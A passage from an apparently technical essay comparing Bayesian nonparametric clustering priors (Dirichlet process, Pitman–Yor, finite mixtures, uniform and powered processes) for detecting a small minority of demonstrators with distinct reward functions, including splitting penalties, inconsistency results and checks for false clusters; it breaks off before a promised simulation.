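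The first test used measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. As α rose from 0.1 to 4, the expected number of clusters in the data stayed close to three, but the number predicted for another 150 flowers rose from 3.0 to 5.6. In a second test, on gene activity in infected mice, α ranged from 0.1 to 12. The probability that two genes shared a cluster changed by no more than about 0.03 for any pair.

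The method can also change the shape of the prior on the groups' shares, which varying α alone can't do. For the mouse genes, a change chosen to have a large effect moved the results about ten times as much as changing α did. Giordano and colleagues still thought it was unlikely to alter any scientific conclusion.

These results are reassuring only for groups with plenty of evidence. Each iris species made up 50 of the 150 flowers, a far larger share than a 5% minority. The average number of clusters can also stay almost constant while a small group gains or loses its own cluster. A better check on a minority is therefore the probability that its suspected members are clustered together and apart from the majority.

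### A prior for finding a 5% group

Suppose an analyst with 100 demonstrators believes that most of them share one reward type and that one or two rarer types exist, perhaps with a 5% share. The analyst would then expect about three clusters. Zito and colleagues calculate that Gamma(2, 4) implies an average of 3.2 clusters among 100 people, so that hyperprior is a reasonable starting point.

The analyst next checks the shares implied by Gamma(2, 4). A random demonstrator has a 73% chance of belonging to a component with more than half of the population, and a 40% chance of belonging to one with more than 90%. The 73% exceeds the 40% threshold in Lee's illustrations, so by that standard the prior allows too much dominance. But this analyst expects a dominant majority, so 73% is, if anything, too low, and adjusting the prior to reduce dominance would make it fit that expectation less well.

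The analyst might instead choose α to give an 80% chance that a random demonstrator's component holds more than 90% of the population. That requires an α of about 0.1, which also implies a 60% chance that the sample contains no second cluster. A Dirichlet process can't express confidence in both a large majority and the existence of a small minority, because a single parameter controls both. Lee recommends a more flexible model, such as a Pitman–Yor process, when two firm judgements conflict in this way.

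Before switching models, the analyst should see how much the choice matters for the group in question.

| Prior on α | Expected clusters among 100 | Effective α for the first split | Choices each, five people | Choices, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 5.2 | 1 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Gamma(7.13, 7.41) | 5.0 | 0.60 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| Gamma(2, 4) | 3.2 | 0.23 | 12.9 | 19.6 |
| Gamma(1, 1) | 4.8 | 0.17 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
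| Gamma(0.62, 0.56) | 5.0 | 0.12 | 13.3 | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 21.9 |

For a group of five, the highest and lowest requirements differ by 1.3 choices per person. I would keep the Gamma(2, 4) prior on α, because it matches what the analyst believes about the number of types, and spend the remaining effort on collecting choices. With that prior, the group needs about 19 choices per person for a 90% chance that separation will be the more probable result, compared with 18 when α is fixed at 1.

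The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 26% chance of including three or fewer of its members. Three members would need about 15 choices each to reach even odds under Gamma(2, 4).

If only 12 choices can be collected from each person, the prior determines the result. When the choices occur in the expected proportions, the odds of separating the five people rather than merging everyone are 9 to 1 in favour at α = 10, about even at α = 1 and 11 to 1 against at α = 0.1. With 19 choices each, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour even at α = 0.1.

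## Pitman–Yor and other priors on group sizes

The discount σ in the Pitman–Yor process shifts weight from occupied tables to new ones, which produces many more small clusters. The discount makes a lone dissenter easier to separate but raises the splitting penalty for the group of five in the running example, so the process does not help every minority an analyst might worry about.

### The Pitman–Yor odds

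De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, give the probability of a whole partition, which again comes from multiplying the seating probabilities:

P(partition) = (θ + σ)(θ + 2σ) … (θ + (K − 1)σ) × w(n_1) × … × w(n_K) / [(θ + 1)(θ + 2) … (θ + N − 1)]

Here w(n) = (1 − σ)(2 − σ) … (n − 1 − σ), which equals Γ(n − σ)/Γ(1 − σ), and w(1) = 1. The factors θ + σ, θ + 2σ, … are the weights for opening the second table, the third table and so on. For three people at one table and one at another, with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5/(2 × 3 × 4), or about 0.047. The Dirichlet process with α = 1 gave 1/12, or about 0.083.

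Now suppose that K clusters exist and we split one of them, with a + b members, into a majority of a and a minority of b. The factors for the other clusters cancel, and so does the denominator. The prior odds of splitting are

(θ + Kσ) × Γ(a − σ) Γ(b − σ) / [Γ(1 − σ) Γ(a + b − σ)]

Setting σ = 0 gives the Dirichlet process odds. The main difference when σ > 0 is that the odds also depend on K, the number of existing clusters, because each one adds σ to the weight for opening another.

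The next table shows each step as the five minority members move one at a time out of a single cluster of 100, with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Minority member | Weight for staying | Weight for leaving | Cost in nats | Cost under a Dirichlet process, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.5 | 1.5 | 4.18 | 4.60 |
| Second | 97.5 | 0.5 | 5.27 | 4.58 |
| Third | 96.5 | 1.5 | 4.16 | 3.88 |
| Fourth | 95.5 | 2.5 | 3.64 | 3.47 |
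| Fifth | 94.5 | 3.5 | 3.30 | 3.17 |
| All five | | | 20.56 | 19.70 |

Under a Pitman–Yor prior, the first member of a small group splits off more easily than under the Dirichlet process, but it is harder for each later member to join. The second member is affected most, because a discount of 0.5 halves the weight of a cluster of one. In the left-or-right example, a lone dissenter needs 14.2 choices to reach even odds instead of 15.4, while each member of the group of five needs 12.6 instead of 12.1.

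For a minority much smaller than the cluster it leaves, dividing the Pitman–Yor odds by the Dirichlet process odds gives approximately

(θ + Kσ)/α × b^(−σ)/Γ(1 − σ)

The first factor reflects the easier opening of a new cluster, and the second the lower weights for joining it. For our group of five, the product is 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.38. The exact ratio is 0.42, so the discount cuts the group's prior odds by more than half. (For a group of one, nobody has to join later, and the second factor should be exactly 1.)

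The first factor grows with K and the second shrinks with b, so the discount helps small groups when many clusters already exist. The table gives the penalty for splitting b people from a cluster of 100, by the total number of clusters before the split.

| Prior | Clusters already present | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 52.0 |
| Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 5 | 3.3 | 19.7 | 51.2 |
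| Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 10 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 50.7 |
| Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 20 | 2.2 | 18.6 | 50.0 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | any number | 4.6 | 19.7 | 50.5 |

The discount helps a group of five only if at least six clusters exist, and a group of 20 only if at least 12 exist. A hyperprior on α also makes later splits easier than the first, but it changes the penalty by the same amount for every group size.

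The discount also affects whether the five people are grouped together. Under this Pitman–Yor prior, five clusters of one person each are eight times as probable as one cluster of all five. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, the single cluster is 24 times as probable as the five separate ones. The choices favour the single cluster, because one reward is inferred from all 60 choices instead of five rewards from 12 choices each. With a reward as simple as left or right, that advantage is only a few nats.

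Lee suggests a Pitman–Yor process for analysts who are confident of both a large majority and a small minority. But the extra parameter doesn't help the analyst who wanted an 80% chance that a random demonstrator's component holds more than 90% of the population. A Dirichlet process that meets this target leaves a 60% chance that a sample of 100 contains no second cluster. Under a Pitman–Yor process that also meets it, with σ = 0.5 and θ = −0.435, that chance is 66%, because much of the remaining population lies in components too rare to appear among 100 people.

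### Priors with the same expected number of clusters

Comparing θ = 1 with α = 1 is a little unfair, because the two priors expect very different numbers of clusters. A formula in De Blasi and colleagues' survey gives the expected number under a Pitman–Yor process:

(θ/σ) × [Γ(θ + σ + N) Γ(θ) / (Γ(θ + σ) Γ(θ + N)) − 1]

For N = 100, the expected number of clusters is 20.7 under a Pitman–Yor prior with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and 5.2 under a Dirichlet process with α = 1. Raising the Dirichlet process's expected number to 20.7 requires an α of about 7.6.

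Raising α to 7.6 lowers the penalty for any group by 2.0 nats. The penalties become 2.6 nats for one person, 17.7 for five and 48.5 for 20, all well below the Pitman–Yor penalties when only one cluster exists. The lone dissenter needs 9.4 choices under the matched Dirichlet process and 14.2 under the Pitman–Yor process. Each member of the group of five needs 10.9 and 12.6 choices, respectively.

Even in a fragmented population, the matched Dirichlet process often has a lower splitting penalty than the Pitman–Yor process. The Pitman–Yor penalty becomes lower for a single person once 14 clusters exist, for a group of five once 53 exist, and for a group of 20 once 104 exist. If only the splitting penalty mattered, an analyst who expects about 20 reward types and cares about groups of five or more would therefore do better with the Dirichlet process.

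The expected number of clusters under a prior may be badly wrong. De Blasi and colleagues tested this case with 50 observations from two well-separated normal distributions, using several priors under which the expected number of clusters was 25. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 19.2, the most probable number of clusters in the posterior was nine, and two clusters had a probability of 0.1%. Under a Pitman–Yor process with σ = 0.73 and θ = 1, the most probable number was two, with a probability of 46%.

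The seating weights explain the difference. With two clusters, the weight for opening a third is 19.2 under that Dirichlet process, but 1 + 2 × 0.73 = 2.5 under the Pitman–Yor process. The two weights become equal at 25 clusters. A Pitman–Yor prior can therefore have a high expected number of clusters without putting a large weight on new ones when few exist, which protects an analyst who overestimated the number of reward types. The two groups in this test were about equally large, so it doesn't show whether inference with the same prior would find a 5% minority. The test also fixed α, and a hyperprior on α might have removed much of the Dirichlet process's disadvantage.

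The discount σ can also have a prior. *Frequency of Frequencies Distributions and Size Dependent Exchangeable Random Partitions* (2016) uses a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for σ and a gamma prior for θ, and updates both during sampling. When σ is fixed, the probability that the next person starts a new cluster depends on the number of clusters but not on their sizes. De Blasi and colleagues point out that a prior on σ makes this probability depend on the sizes too. A dataset full of single-member clusters suggests a large σ, which makes it easier to separate further lone dissenters but harder to separate pairs.

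### When reward types might follow a power law

Researchers usually choose a Pitman–Yor process because many real populations have a few very common types and very many rare ones. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, distinguish two patterns. In the first, the number of clusters grows in proportion to N^σ as the sample size N grows. In the second, the number of clusters with exactly j members falls in proportion to j^(−1−σ) for large j. The Pitman–Yor process produces both patterns and the Dirichlet process produces neither. *Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model* (2026), which divides a time series into successive regimes, uses σ to control how quickly the number of regimes grows.

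With σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the sample multiplies the number of clusters by roughly ten. The expected number of clusters rises from 20.7 among 100 people to 224 among 10,000 under the Pitman–Yor prior above, and from 20.7 to 55 under the matched Dirichlet process. In a large sample from this Pitman–Yor prior, about half of all clusters have one member, an eighth have two, and fewer than 3% have exactly five.

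Broderick and colleagues list cases where researchers have observed power laws, including the number of species in each plant genus, city populations, the words in documents and the number of papers each scientist publishes. The list does not include reward types, but they could plausibly follow a power law where people can want an unlimited variety of things, as with tastes in music or requests to a general-purpose assistant. In a task with only a few sensible aims, such as sorting onions, new demonstrators would soon stop revealing new reward types.

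An analyst can compare these possibilities by fitting the model to random subsets of the demonstrators. If the number of well-supported clusters rises by a similar factor each time the subset doubles, a power law is plausible. If it rises by a similar amount, a Dirichlet process fits better, and if it levels off, the number of types is probably finite. This check requires many choices per person, because otherwise the count mostly reflects the prior. A rising count can also be an artefact, since *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) shows that these mixtures can give the wrong number of components.

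Fan, Zeng and Cao (2013), in *Non-parametric Power-law Data Clustering*, extend the idea to k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Their method opens a new cluster when a point's distance from every existing centre exceeds a threshold, and it lowers that threshold as the number of clusters grows. They warn that conventional methods tend to merge small clusters into large ones or treat them as noise. But they had to add a step that merges nearby centres, because the lower threshold can produce small clusters that should not be separate.

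### Mixtures with a finite number of types

The Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes both assume infinitely many components in the population. Miller and Harrison study an alternative called a mixture of finite mixtures. It first draws the number of components, k, from a distribution p(k) that the analyst chooses, then draws the components' shares from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ. When γ = 1, every set of shares is equally likely.

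The seating rule resembles the earlier ones. With t clusters present, the next person joins a cluster of size n with weight n + γ and opens a new one with weight γ V_N(t + 1)/V_N(t). The coefficient V_N(t) comes from averaging over the possible numbers of components:

V_N(t) = Σ_k p(k) × k(k − 1) … (k − t + 1) / [γk(γk + 1) … (γk + N − 1)]

*Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) notes that a mixture with a fixed number of components is a Pitman–Yor process with a negative discount, σ = −γ. Each existing cluster's weight is therefore its size plus γ, rather than its size minus a positive σ. An analyst can keep a Dirichlet process sampler and replace only the two weights, one for joining an existing cluster and one for starting a new one, as *Bayesian Clustering for Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Models* (2019) does in a method for clustering people.

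The prior odds of splitting a cluster when t clusters exist are

[V_N(t + 1)/V_N(t)] × Γ(a + γ) Γ(b + γ) / [Γ(γ) Γ(a + b + γ)]

In their simulations, Miller and Harrison set γ = 1 and used a geometric distribution on the number of components, in which each additional component multiplies the probability by 0.9. With 100 demonstrators in one cluster, the first person to leave it has a weight of only 0.018, compared with 1 under a Dirichlet process with α = 1. Later members join the new cluster more easily, with weights 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but this doesn't offset the low weight for the first person. The splitting penalty is 8.6 nats for one person, 22.1 for five and 51.7 for 20.

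The extra penalty has a simple form. For large N and γ = 1, this prior's odds for the first split are about

2 × p(2)/p(1) × (b/N)(1 − b/N)

times the Dirichlet process odds at α = 1. The extra penalty therefore depends on the minority's share. It is about 2.4 nats for a 5% minority of any size, but for five people among 10,000 it is 7.0 nats, which brings their total to 49.9.

This happens because a mixture of finite mixtures tends to produce clusters of comparable size. We can see this by assuming that 100 people form exactly two clusters and working out how big the smaller one is likely to be. The answer doesn't depend on α, θ or p(k), so it isolates what each prior implies about sizes.

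| Size of the smaller cluster | Finite mixtures, γ = 1 | Dirichlet process | Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2.0% | 19.5% | 50.8% |
| 5 or fewer | 10% | 45% | 77% |
| Exactly 5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Exactly 20 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Of the three priors, the Dirichlet process gives the most probability to a minority of exactly five. The Pitman–Yor process puts about half of its probability on a single outlier, leaving less for everything else.

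If the analyst is certain that exactly two types exist, the penalty for splitting off five people falls to 18.1 nats. This is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose five people from 100, which is 75 million, so knowing the number of types doesn't help the learner work out who belongs to which type.

Miller and Harrison warn that samplers that move one person at a time can be even slower with this model than with a Dirichlet process, and recommend Jain and Neal's split-merge moves.

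Which prior works best depends on the true group sizes. Lee and Sang describe simulations by Legramanti and colleagues of a network whose communities were fairly equal in size. A prior with σ = −1 gave better results than priors with larger σ, which favour unequal sizes. This result is encouraging for two large factions, but it is little evidence about a minority of 5%.

### Removing the advantage of large clusters

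The uniform process, which Wallach and colleagues analyse, removes the rich-get-richer property. The next person joins each of the K existing clusters with probability 1/(K + θ), whatever its size, and opens a new one with probability θ/(K + θ). The expected number of clusters grows like √(2θN), which is about 14 for θ = 1 and N = 100. In their simulations, the expected number of clusters of each size was close to θ, so large and small clusters were about equally common.

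The uniform process is not exchangeable. Suppose Ann and Bob sit together and Carol sits alone, with θ = 1. If they arrive in that order, the probability of this seating is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If Carol arrives second, it is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, because Bob then has two occupied tables to choose from.

For our 100 demonstrators, the prior odds of the separate partition are (2/3)^R, where R is the number of people who arrive after the second cluster opens. If the five minority members arrive last, R is 4 and the splitting penalty is 1.6 nats. If a majority member arrives first and a minority member second, R is 98 and the penalty is 39.7 nats. Over random arrival orders, the penalty averages 33.7 nats, with a standard deviation of more than 5.

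This average is much higher than the Dirichlet process penalty of 19.7, even though large clusters no longer have an advantage. Once two tables exist, the uniform process makes newcomers equally likely to join either one, so a partition with 95 people at one table and five at the other incurs a penalty at nearly every step.

Wallach and colleagues found that reordering real data had little effect on the probabilities of the partitions they examined, and they concluded that the loss of exchangeability was not a serious problem there. A small minority beside one large majority is a harder case. They also note that earlier work ignored the order during inference, and they provide a sampler that is correct for a fixed order. A sampler that treated everyone as the last to arrive would give staying and leaving equal weight at θ = 1, so the splitting penalty would be zero for every group. Under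 the same seating rule, a sampler that respects the order can give a penalty of 34 nats.

Lee and Sang construct an exchangeable prior that favours neither even nor uneven group sizes. It is the limit of a mixture of finite mixtures as γ grows, where all the types in a population are equally common. In one of their examples, the number of types is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 3. With 100 demonstrators, the penalty for the first split is then 67.5 nats, whether the minority has one member or 50. If there were two equally common types, a particular division into 95 and five would be as probable as a particular division into 50 and 50, just as all sequences of 100 fair coin tosses are equally probable.

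### Powered processes

A powered Chinese restaurant process changes how strongly cluster size affects which cluster a person joins. The weight for joining a cluster of n people becomes n^r, and the weight for opening a new one is still α. Setting r = 1 gives the Dirichlet process, and r = 0 gives the uniform process.

Lu, Li and Dunson (2018), in *Reducing over-clustering via the powered Chinese restaurant process*, use an exponent r above 1 to suppress small clusters that they consider unnecessary. They choose r by cross-validation, which gave 1.05 for images of handwritten digits and 1.11 for eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. In a simulation with 2,000 points from three overlapping groups, the average number of clusters was 5.8 under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, 4.0 when they tuned α using the true number of groups, and 3.5 with the powered process. They didn't test a small but real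 group, so the experiment can't show how often the method would remove one.

Poux-Medard, Velcin and Loudcher (2021), in *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions*, also consider exponents below 1. One of their examples is a small news story on Twitter, which a Dirichlet process might absorb into a larger topic if the two are too similar. They argue that the Pitman–Yor process doesn't solve this problem, because a cluster's weight still rises by 1 with each new member. The penalties for the group of five support their argument.

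Like the uniform process, a powered process is not exchangeable if we read it as a rule for people arriving in order. But the sampler that Lu and colleagues use shuffles the data and treats each point as the last to arrive. By Lee and Sang's analysis of such rules, the weights in that sampler correspond to an exchangeable prior for a fixed N, proportional to

α^K × [(n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)!]^r

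At α = 1, the splitting penalty is therefore exactly r times the Dirichlet process penalty. For five people, an exponent of 1.11 raises the penalty from 19.7 to 21.9 nats, and an exponent of 0.5 lowers it to 9.8, which would reduce the requirement in the left-or-right example from 12.1 choices per person to about 6.4.

That reduction comes with a higher risk of finding false groups. With an exponent of 0.5, the prior odds summed over all 75 million possible groups of five make "some five people are apart from the rest" about 4,000 times as probable as "everyone is together", compared with 0.21 times under the Dirichlet process. The learner could therefore easily treat the five most unusual members of a uniform population as a cluster.

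Under the prior for a fixed N, adding people also changes the probabilities for those already present. A team that keeps recruiting demonstrators would therefore use a slightly different prior for the same people after each batch.

### Splitting costs compared

The last table lists the penalties for splitting b people from a single cluster of 100. Its final row is a benchmark for an analyst who knows there are two types and exactly how common each is. In that case the penalty per member is ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the minority's share, or 2.9 nats for a 5% minority.

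| Prior | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 50.5 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 7.6 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 48.5 |
| Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 52.0 |
| Finite mixtures, γ = 1, geometric p(k) | 8.6 | 22.1 | 51.7 |
| Finite mixtures, γ = 1, exactly two types | 4.6 | 18.1 | 47.7 |
| Balance-neutral, 1 + Poisson(3) types | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Uniform process, θ = 1, average over orders | 20.1 | 33.7 | 38.5 |
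| Powered, r = 1.11, α = 1 | 5.1 | 21.9 | 56.1 |
| Powered, r = 0.5, α = 1 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 25.3 |
| Two types with known shares | 4.6 | 14.7 | 27.7 |

For five people, the Dirichlet process, Pitman–Yor and finite-mixture rows range from 17.7 to 22.1 nats, or 10.9 to 13.5 choices per person. Even an analyst who knows the shares needs 9.2 choices from each of the five. The prior matters more for a lone dissenter, who needs about 9 choices under the Dirichlet process with α = 7.6 and about 27 under the finite mixture with a geometric p(k).

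## Small clusters that match no real group

The priors that absorb real minorities can also produce clusters that match no real group. Suppose all 100 demonstrators have the same reward function, go left 80% of the time and make 12 choices each. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, some of them will still often end up in clusters of their own.

With the uniform base distribution, a new cluster gives each possible number of right choices, from 0 to 12, a probability of 1/13. The likelihood ratio for separating one person is therefore 1/13 divided by the probability of that person's count under the shared reward. The table shows this ratio multiplied by the prior odds of 1/99, assuming for simplicity that the learner already knows the shared reward.

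| Right choices out of 12 | Expected people among 100 | Odds of a cluster of one against everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 92.7 | 0.003 to 0.011 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

A person is more likely to be placed alone than merged only if they made eight or more right choices, and about 6% of such populations contain someone who did. But in a typical population of 100 people, where the highest count is six, the small odds of each person being alone rather than merged add up to 0.56. The same calculation for all 4,950 pairs adds another 0.24. The correct partition therefore has a posterior probability of at most 1/1.80, or 56%, and larger false clusters reduce it further.

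More choices per person help, lowering the total for single people from 0.56 to about 0.3 at 48 choices each. The total rises with more people, reaching about 0.7 with 10,000 people and 12 choices each.

### Why more people do not remove them

To find the limit of that total, we average the likelihood ratio over a very large population. Each of the 13 possible counts occurs with some probability p and has a likelihood ratio of (1/13)/p, so it contributes 1/13 to the average. The average is therefore exactly 1, and the total odds for one-person clusters approach α. The totals for pairs and groups of three approach α/2 and α/3, and so on. This series diverges, so the posterior probability of a single cluster tends to zero even though everyone has the same reward.

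Miller and Harrison prove a general result of this kind in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*. If the data come from a fixed number of components and the prior's parameters are fixed, the posterior does not concentrate on that number. They were concerned about uses such as population genetics, where researchers had applied a Dirichlet process mixture to genetic data from 216 impalas to count the populations. One of the impala's two subspecies is rare, and officials may rely on such counts in conservation decisions.

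The proof starts with any partition into K clusters and moves one person into a new cluster. This can reduce the prior probability by a factor of order N, because the person may be leaving a cluster that contains most of the population. But there are about N people to choose from, so the resulting partitions together have a prior probability of the same order as the original.

The likelihood must also stay comparable when one person is moved to a new cluster. In the left-or-right example, this move divides the likelihood by at most 13, because no reward makes a record more than 13 times as probable as a new cluster does. At α = 1, the N ways to separate one person therefore have total odds of at least 1/13 relative to a single cluster, so the posterior probability of a single cluster can't exceed 13/14 (93%), whatever the data. When K is larger, the proof must also allow for double counting,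 since the isolated person could have come from any of the K clusters. This weakens the bound by at most a factor of K, which does not depend on N.

The theorem covers both the Dirichlet process and the Pitman–Yor process, and it applies to almost any discrete data, including counts of left and right choices. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends it to a wider family of priors and also covers several finite mixture models that allow more components than the data need.

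### How strongly the posterior favours another cluster

Yang and colleagues measure the tendency with the ratio between the posterior probabilities of K + 1 clusters and K clusters. Their model gives each cluster a normal distribution in one dimension, but they don't assume that the data really follow normal distributions or come from a finite number of components. If the base distribution is uniform over an interval of width W that comfortably contains the data, the ratio under a Pitman–Yor prior is at least a constant times

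(θ + Kσ) / (KW)

Setting σ = 0 and writing α for θ gives the Dirichlet process bound, α/(KW). With θ = α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the Pitman–Yor bound is 1.5 times the Dirichlet process bound when there is one cluster and six times when there are ten. As K increases, the Dirichlet process bound falls towards zero, but the Pitman–Yor bound levels off at a constant times σ/W. The discount therefore makes long chains of false clusters more likely.

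A wider base distribution lowers both bounds, for the same reason it raises the penalty for learning a second reward. With a normal base distribution, the bounds hold only in the limit of large N, and K² replaces K in the denominator.

The true ratio can be much larger than these bounds. Yang and colleagues conclude that, for the Dirichlet process with a uniform base distribution and for every K, K + 1 clusters eventually become more probable than K as long as the data vary at all. They don't know how quickly this happens and warn that it may be very slow, so the result is of limited use for a study with 100 people.

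### What a prior on α can repair

A hyperprior on α reduces the problem because the effective α for the first split is small when most of the data fit one cluster. Under Gamma(1, 1) with 100 people, the effective α is 0.17, which lowers the total for false single-person clusters from 0.56 to about 0.10 and the total for false two-person clusters from 0.24 to about 0.04. A real group of five then needs one more choice per person, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. It seems less worthwhile for a lone dissenter, who needs five more choices.

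Ascolani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable hyperprior on α, the posterior probability of the correct number of clusters can tend to 1. The hyperprior's density must behave like a power of α near zero, and large values of α must be sufficiently improbable. A uniform prior between zero and any fixed maximum meets these conditions, as does a gamma prior with a high enough rate. In their example with uniformly distributed data, the proof requires a rate of at least 38 (Gamma(1, 38) has a mean of 0.026). The theorem therefore does not cover the usual Gamma(1, 1), although a better proof might.

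Their conditions on the data are harder to satisfy. The general theorem requires each component to produce values within a bounded interval that doesn't overlap with any other component's interval. Demonstrations can't meet this requirement, because the Boltzmann-rational model gives every action some probability under every reward, so any record could come from any reward type.

A mixture of finite mixtures also recovers the correct number of components when its other assumptions hold. With the settings used earlier, it would reduce the total for false single-person clusters from 0.56 to about 0.01. But under the same penalty, a real lone dissenter needs about 27 choices, instead of 15, to be recognised.

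### The large clusters can still be right

One misplaced person among a million is enough to make the number of clusters wrong. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, instead examines how much of the population the extra clusters contain.

The analysis uses the stick-breaking construction of the Dirichlet process. We start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction for the first component, then a random fraction of what remains for the second, and so on indefinitely. The length of each piece is that component's share of the population. Each fraction has a Beta(1, α) distribution. When α = 1, this distribution is uniform, and the first five pieces contain 97% of the stick on average.

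Suppose the data come from K true components. Ascolani proves that, in the posterior, all the pieces after the first K have a combined length of at most about 1/√N, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of N. Each true component matches exactly one of the first K pieces, and the errors in its position and share are also about this size. If there is only one true component, representing it with the second piece would require the first piece to be almost empty and the second to take nearly everything left, whereas representing it with the first piece only requires that piece to be long.

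The prior dominates for shares below about 1/√N. To account for all but a share that small, the posterior, like the prior, needs a number of components proportional to ln N. The number of clusters also grows like α ln N, but the share of the data outside the first K components tends to zero at a rate of about 1/√N. Ascolani concludes that the posterior clustering is close to the true one, apart from clusters whose combined share becomes negligible.

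If we ignore the unknown constants, with α = 1 and 10,000 people there would be about nine clusters, with up to 1% of the people, or 100, outside the main ones. With a million people there would be about 14 clusters, with up to 0.1%, or 1,000 people, outside the main ones, so the permitted number rises even though the permitted share falls. A real group of ten among 10,000 is well within this margin, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish it from a false cluster.

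The tiny clusters may also depend on the software, because many programs break the stick into at most a fixed number of pieces instead of infinitely many. Ascolani shows that any maximum of at least K gives equally good rates for the main components, but that the maximum must grow like ln N to reproduce the full clustering.

These results apply to location families, whose components share a shape and differ only in position, so they do not directly cover records of discrete choices. They assume that the likelihood is correct and that α and the true components stay fixed as N grows, which excludes a minority that stays at five people while the majority expands. The claims of growth proportional to ln N also require α to exceed a threshold, though this requirement may only be a limitation of the proof. For the Pitman–Yor process, Ascolani conjectures that the first K components would still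 hold nearly all the weight, but that the number of clusters would grow like N^σ.

### Is the same group there in every sample?

A two-person cluster in one posterior sample is weak evidence of a reward type. In the population of 100 identical people, the total of 0.24 for pairs is also roughly the average number of two-person clusters per sample, so about one sample in five contains at least one. The members usually differ from sample to sample, and even the two most unusual people, who each went right six times, form a cluster of their own in only about 0.5% of samples.

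As with sensitivity to α, a better guide is how often the suspected members cluster together, apart from the majority, across all the samples. Many programs report a posterior similarity matrix, which lists how often each pair of people shares a cluster. High similarity alone is not enough, because two members of the majority also share a cluster nearly all the time. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) also finds that the matrix understates the uncertainty compared with a 95% credible ball, a set of partitions around the best estimate that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

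Page, Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering*, argue that such a ball is hard to interpret because its partitions may share no particular grouping. Their method looks for the largest set of people whose grouping is identical in at least a chosen proportion of samples, such as 95%. It leaves everyone else unassigned and reports how uncertain each of them is. In one simulation, they placed one point midway between four clusters. When the clusters were compact, the method grouped all the other points at the 50% level and left that point unassigned.

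For a suspected minority of five, the output might group three people together with confidence and leave two unassigned. But a stuck sampler will also return the same group every time. Page and colleagues warn that their summary is misleading if the sampler has not explored the posterior properly, so the analyst should compare several runs started from different partitions.

In a reward learner, a real minority's reward should also stay in one region from sample to sample, while the rewards of changing false clusters would be widely scattered. *CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026) describes a similar check, which collects the parameters of every cluster from all the samples and tests whether they form separate clouds. One of its applications groups people by how they move between income levels over time, a sequence of states much like a trajectory.

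### Discarding clusters by size

Another option is to delete small clusters after fitting the model. Alamichel and colleagues prove that an algorithm by Guha and colleagues, which merges and removes surplus clusters, recovers the correct number of components under a Pitman–Yor prior. Their proof covers components that differ only in a one-dimensional position and have a known spread. The algorithm requires as input the rate at which the posterior approaches the truth, and the rate they establish for this prior improves only like a power of ln N. Going from 100 to 10,000 people only doubles ln N. Any rule that discards clusters below a certain size will also discard real minorities smaller than that.

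Summaries that use the whole set of samples can do better. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four normal components, the rarest with a share of 1%. A Dirichlet process mixture with a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior on α often added small extra clusters. Two methods of summarising the samples still returned four clusters in all 50 datasets, removing the false clusters without losing the rare one.

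That rare component was easy to keep because its centre was about five standard deviations from the nearest other centre. The choice of summary also had a large effect. For one dataset, another common method returned 161 clusters. When the fitted model could not represent the correlation within one component, even one of the two successful methods usually reported seven clusters instead of four.

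False clusters may do little harm if the aim is only to estimate each person's preferences. Lee finds that changing the prior can change the number of clusters considerably while most individual estimates barely change. But Lee recommends checking the highest estimates when another prior gives more clusters, because those estimates can change even if the median does not.

### Testing a group on new choices

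The most direct check is to predict choices that weren't used to form the cluster. Suppose the learner has put the two people who each went right six times out of 12 in their own cluster, and so predicts that they will go right half the time. If both belong to the majority, 12 more choices from each will favour the majority's reward by 4.6 nats on average, and the cluster's reward will predict those choices better only about 4% of the time. If both belong to the minority type, which goes right 60% of the time, the cluster's reward will predict better about 99% of the time.

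Holding back existing choices works the same way but leaves fewer for finding the group. With only 12 choices per person, setting aside half would leave far too little evidence to recognise a real group of five. If the suspected members are still available, asking them for new choices avoids this problem.

An analyst who can't collect more data can simulate a population without minorities:

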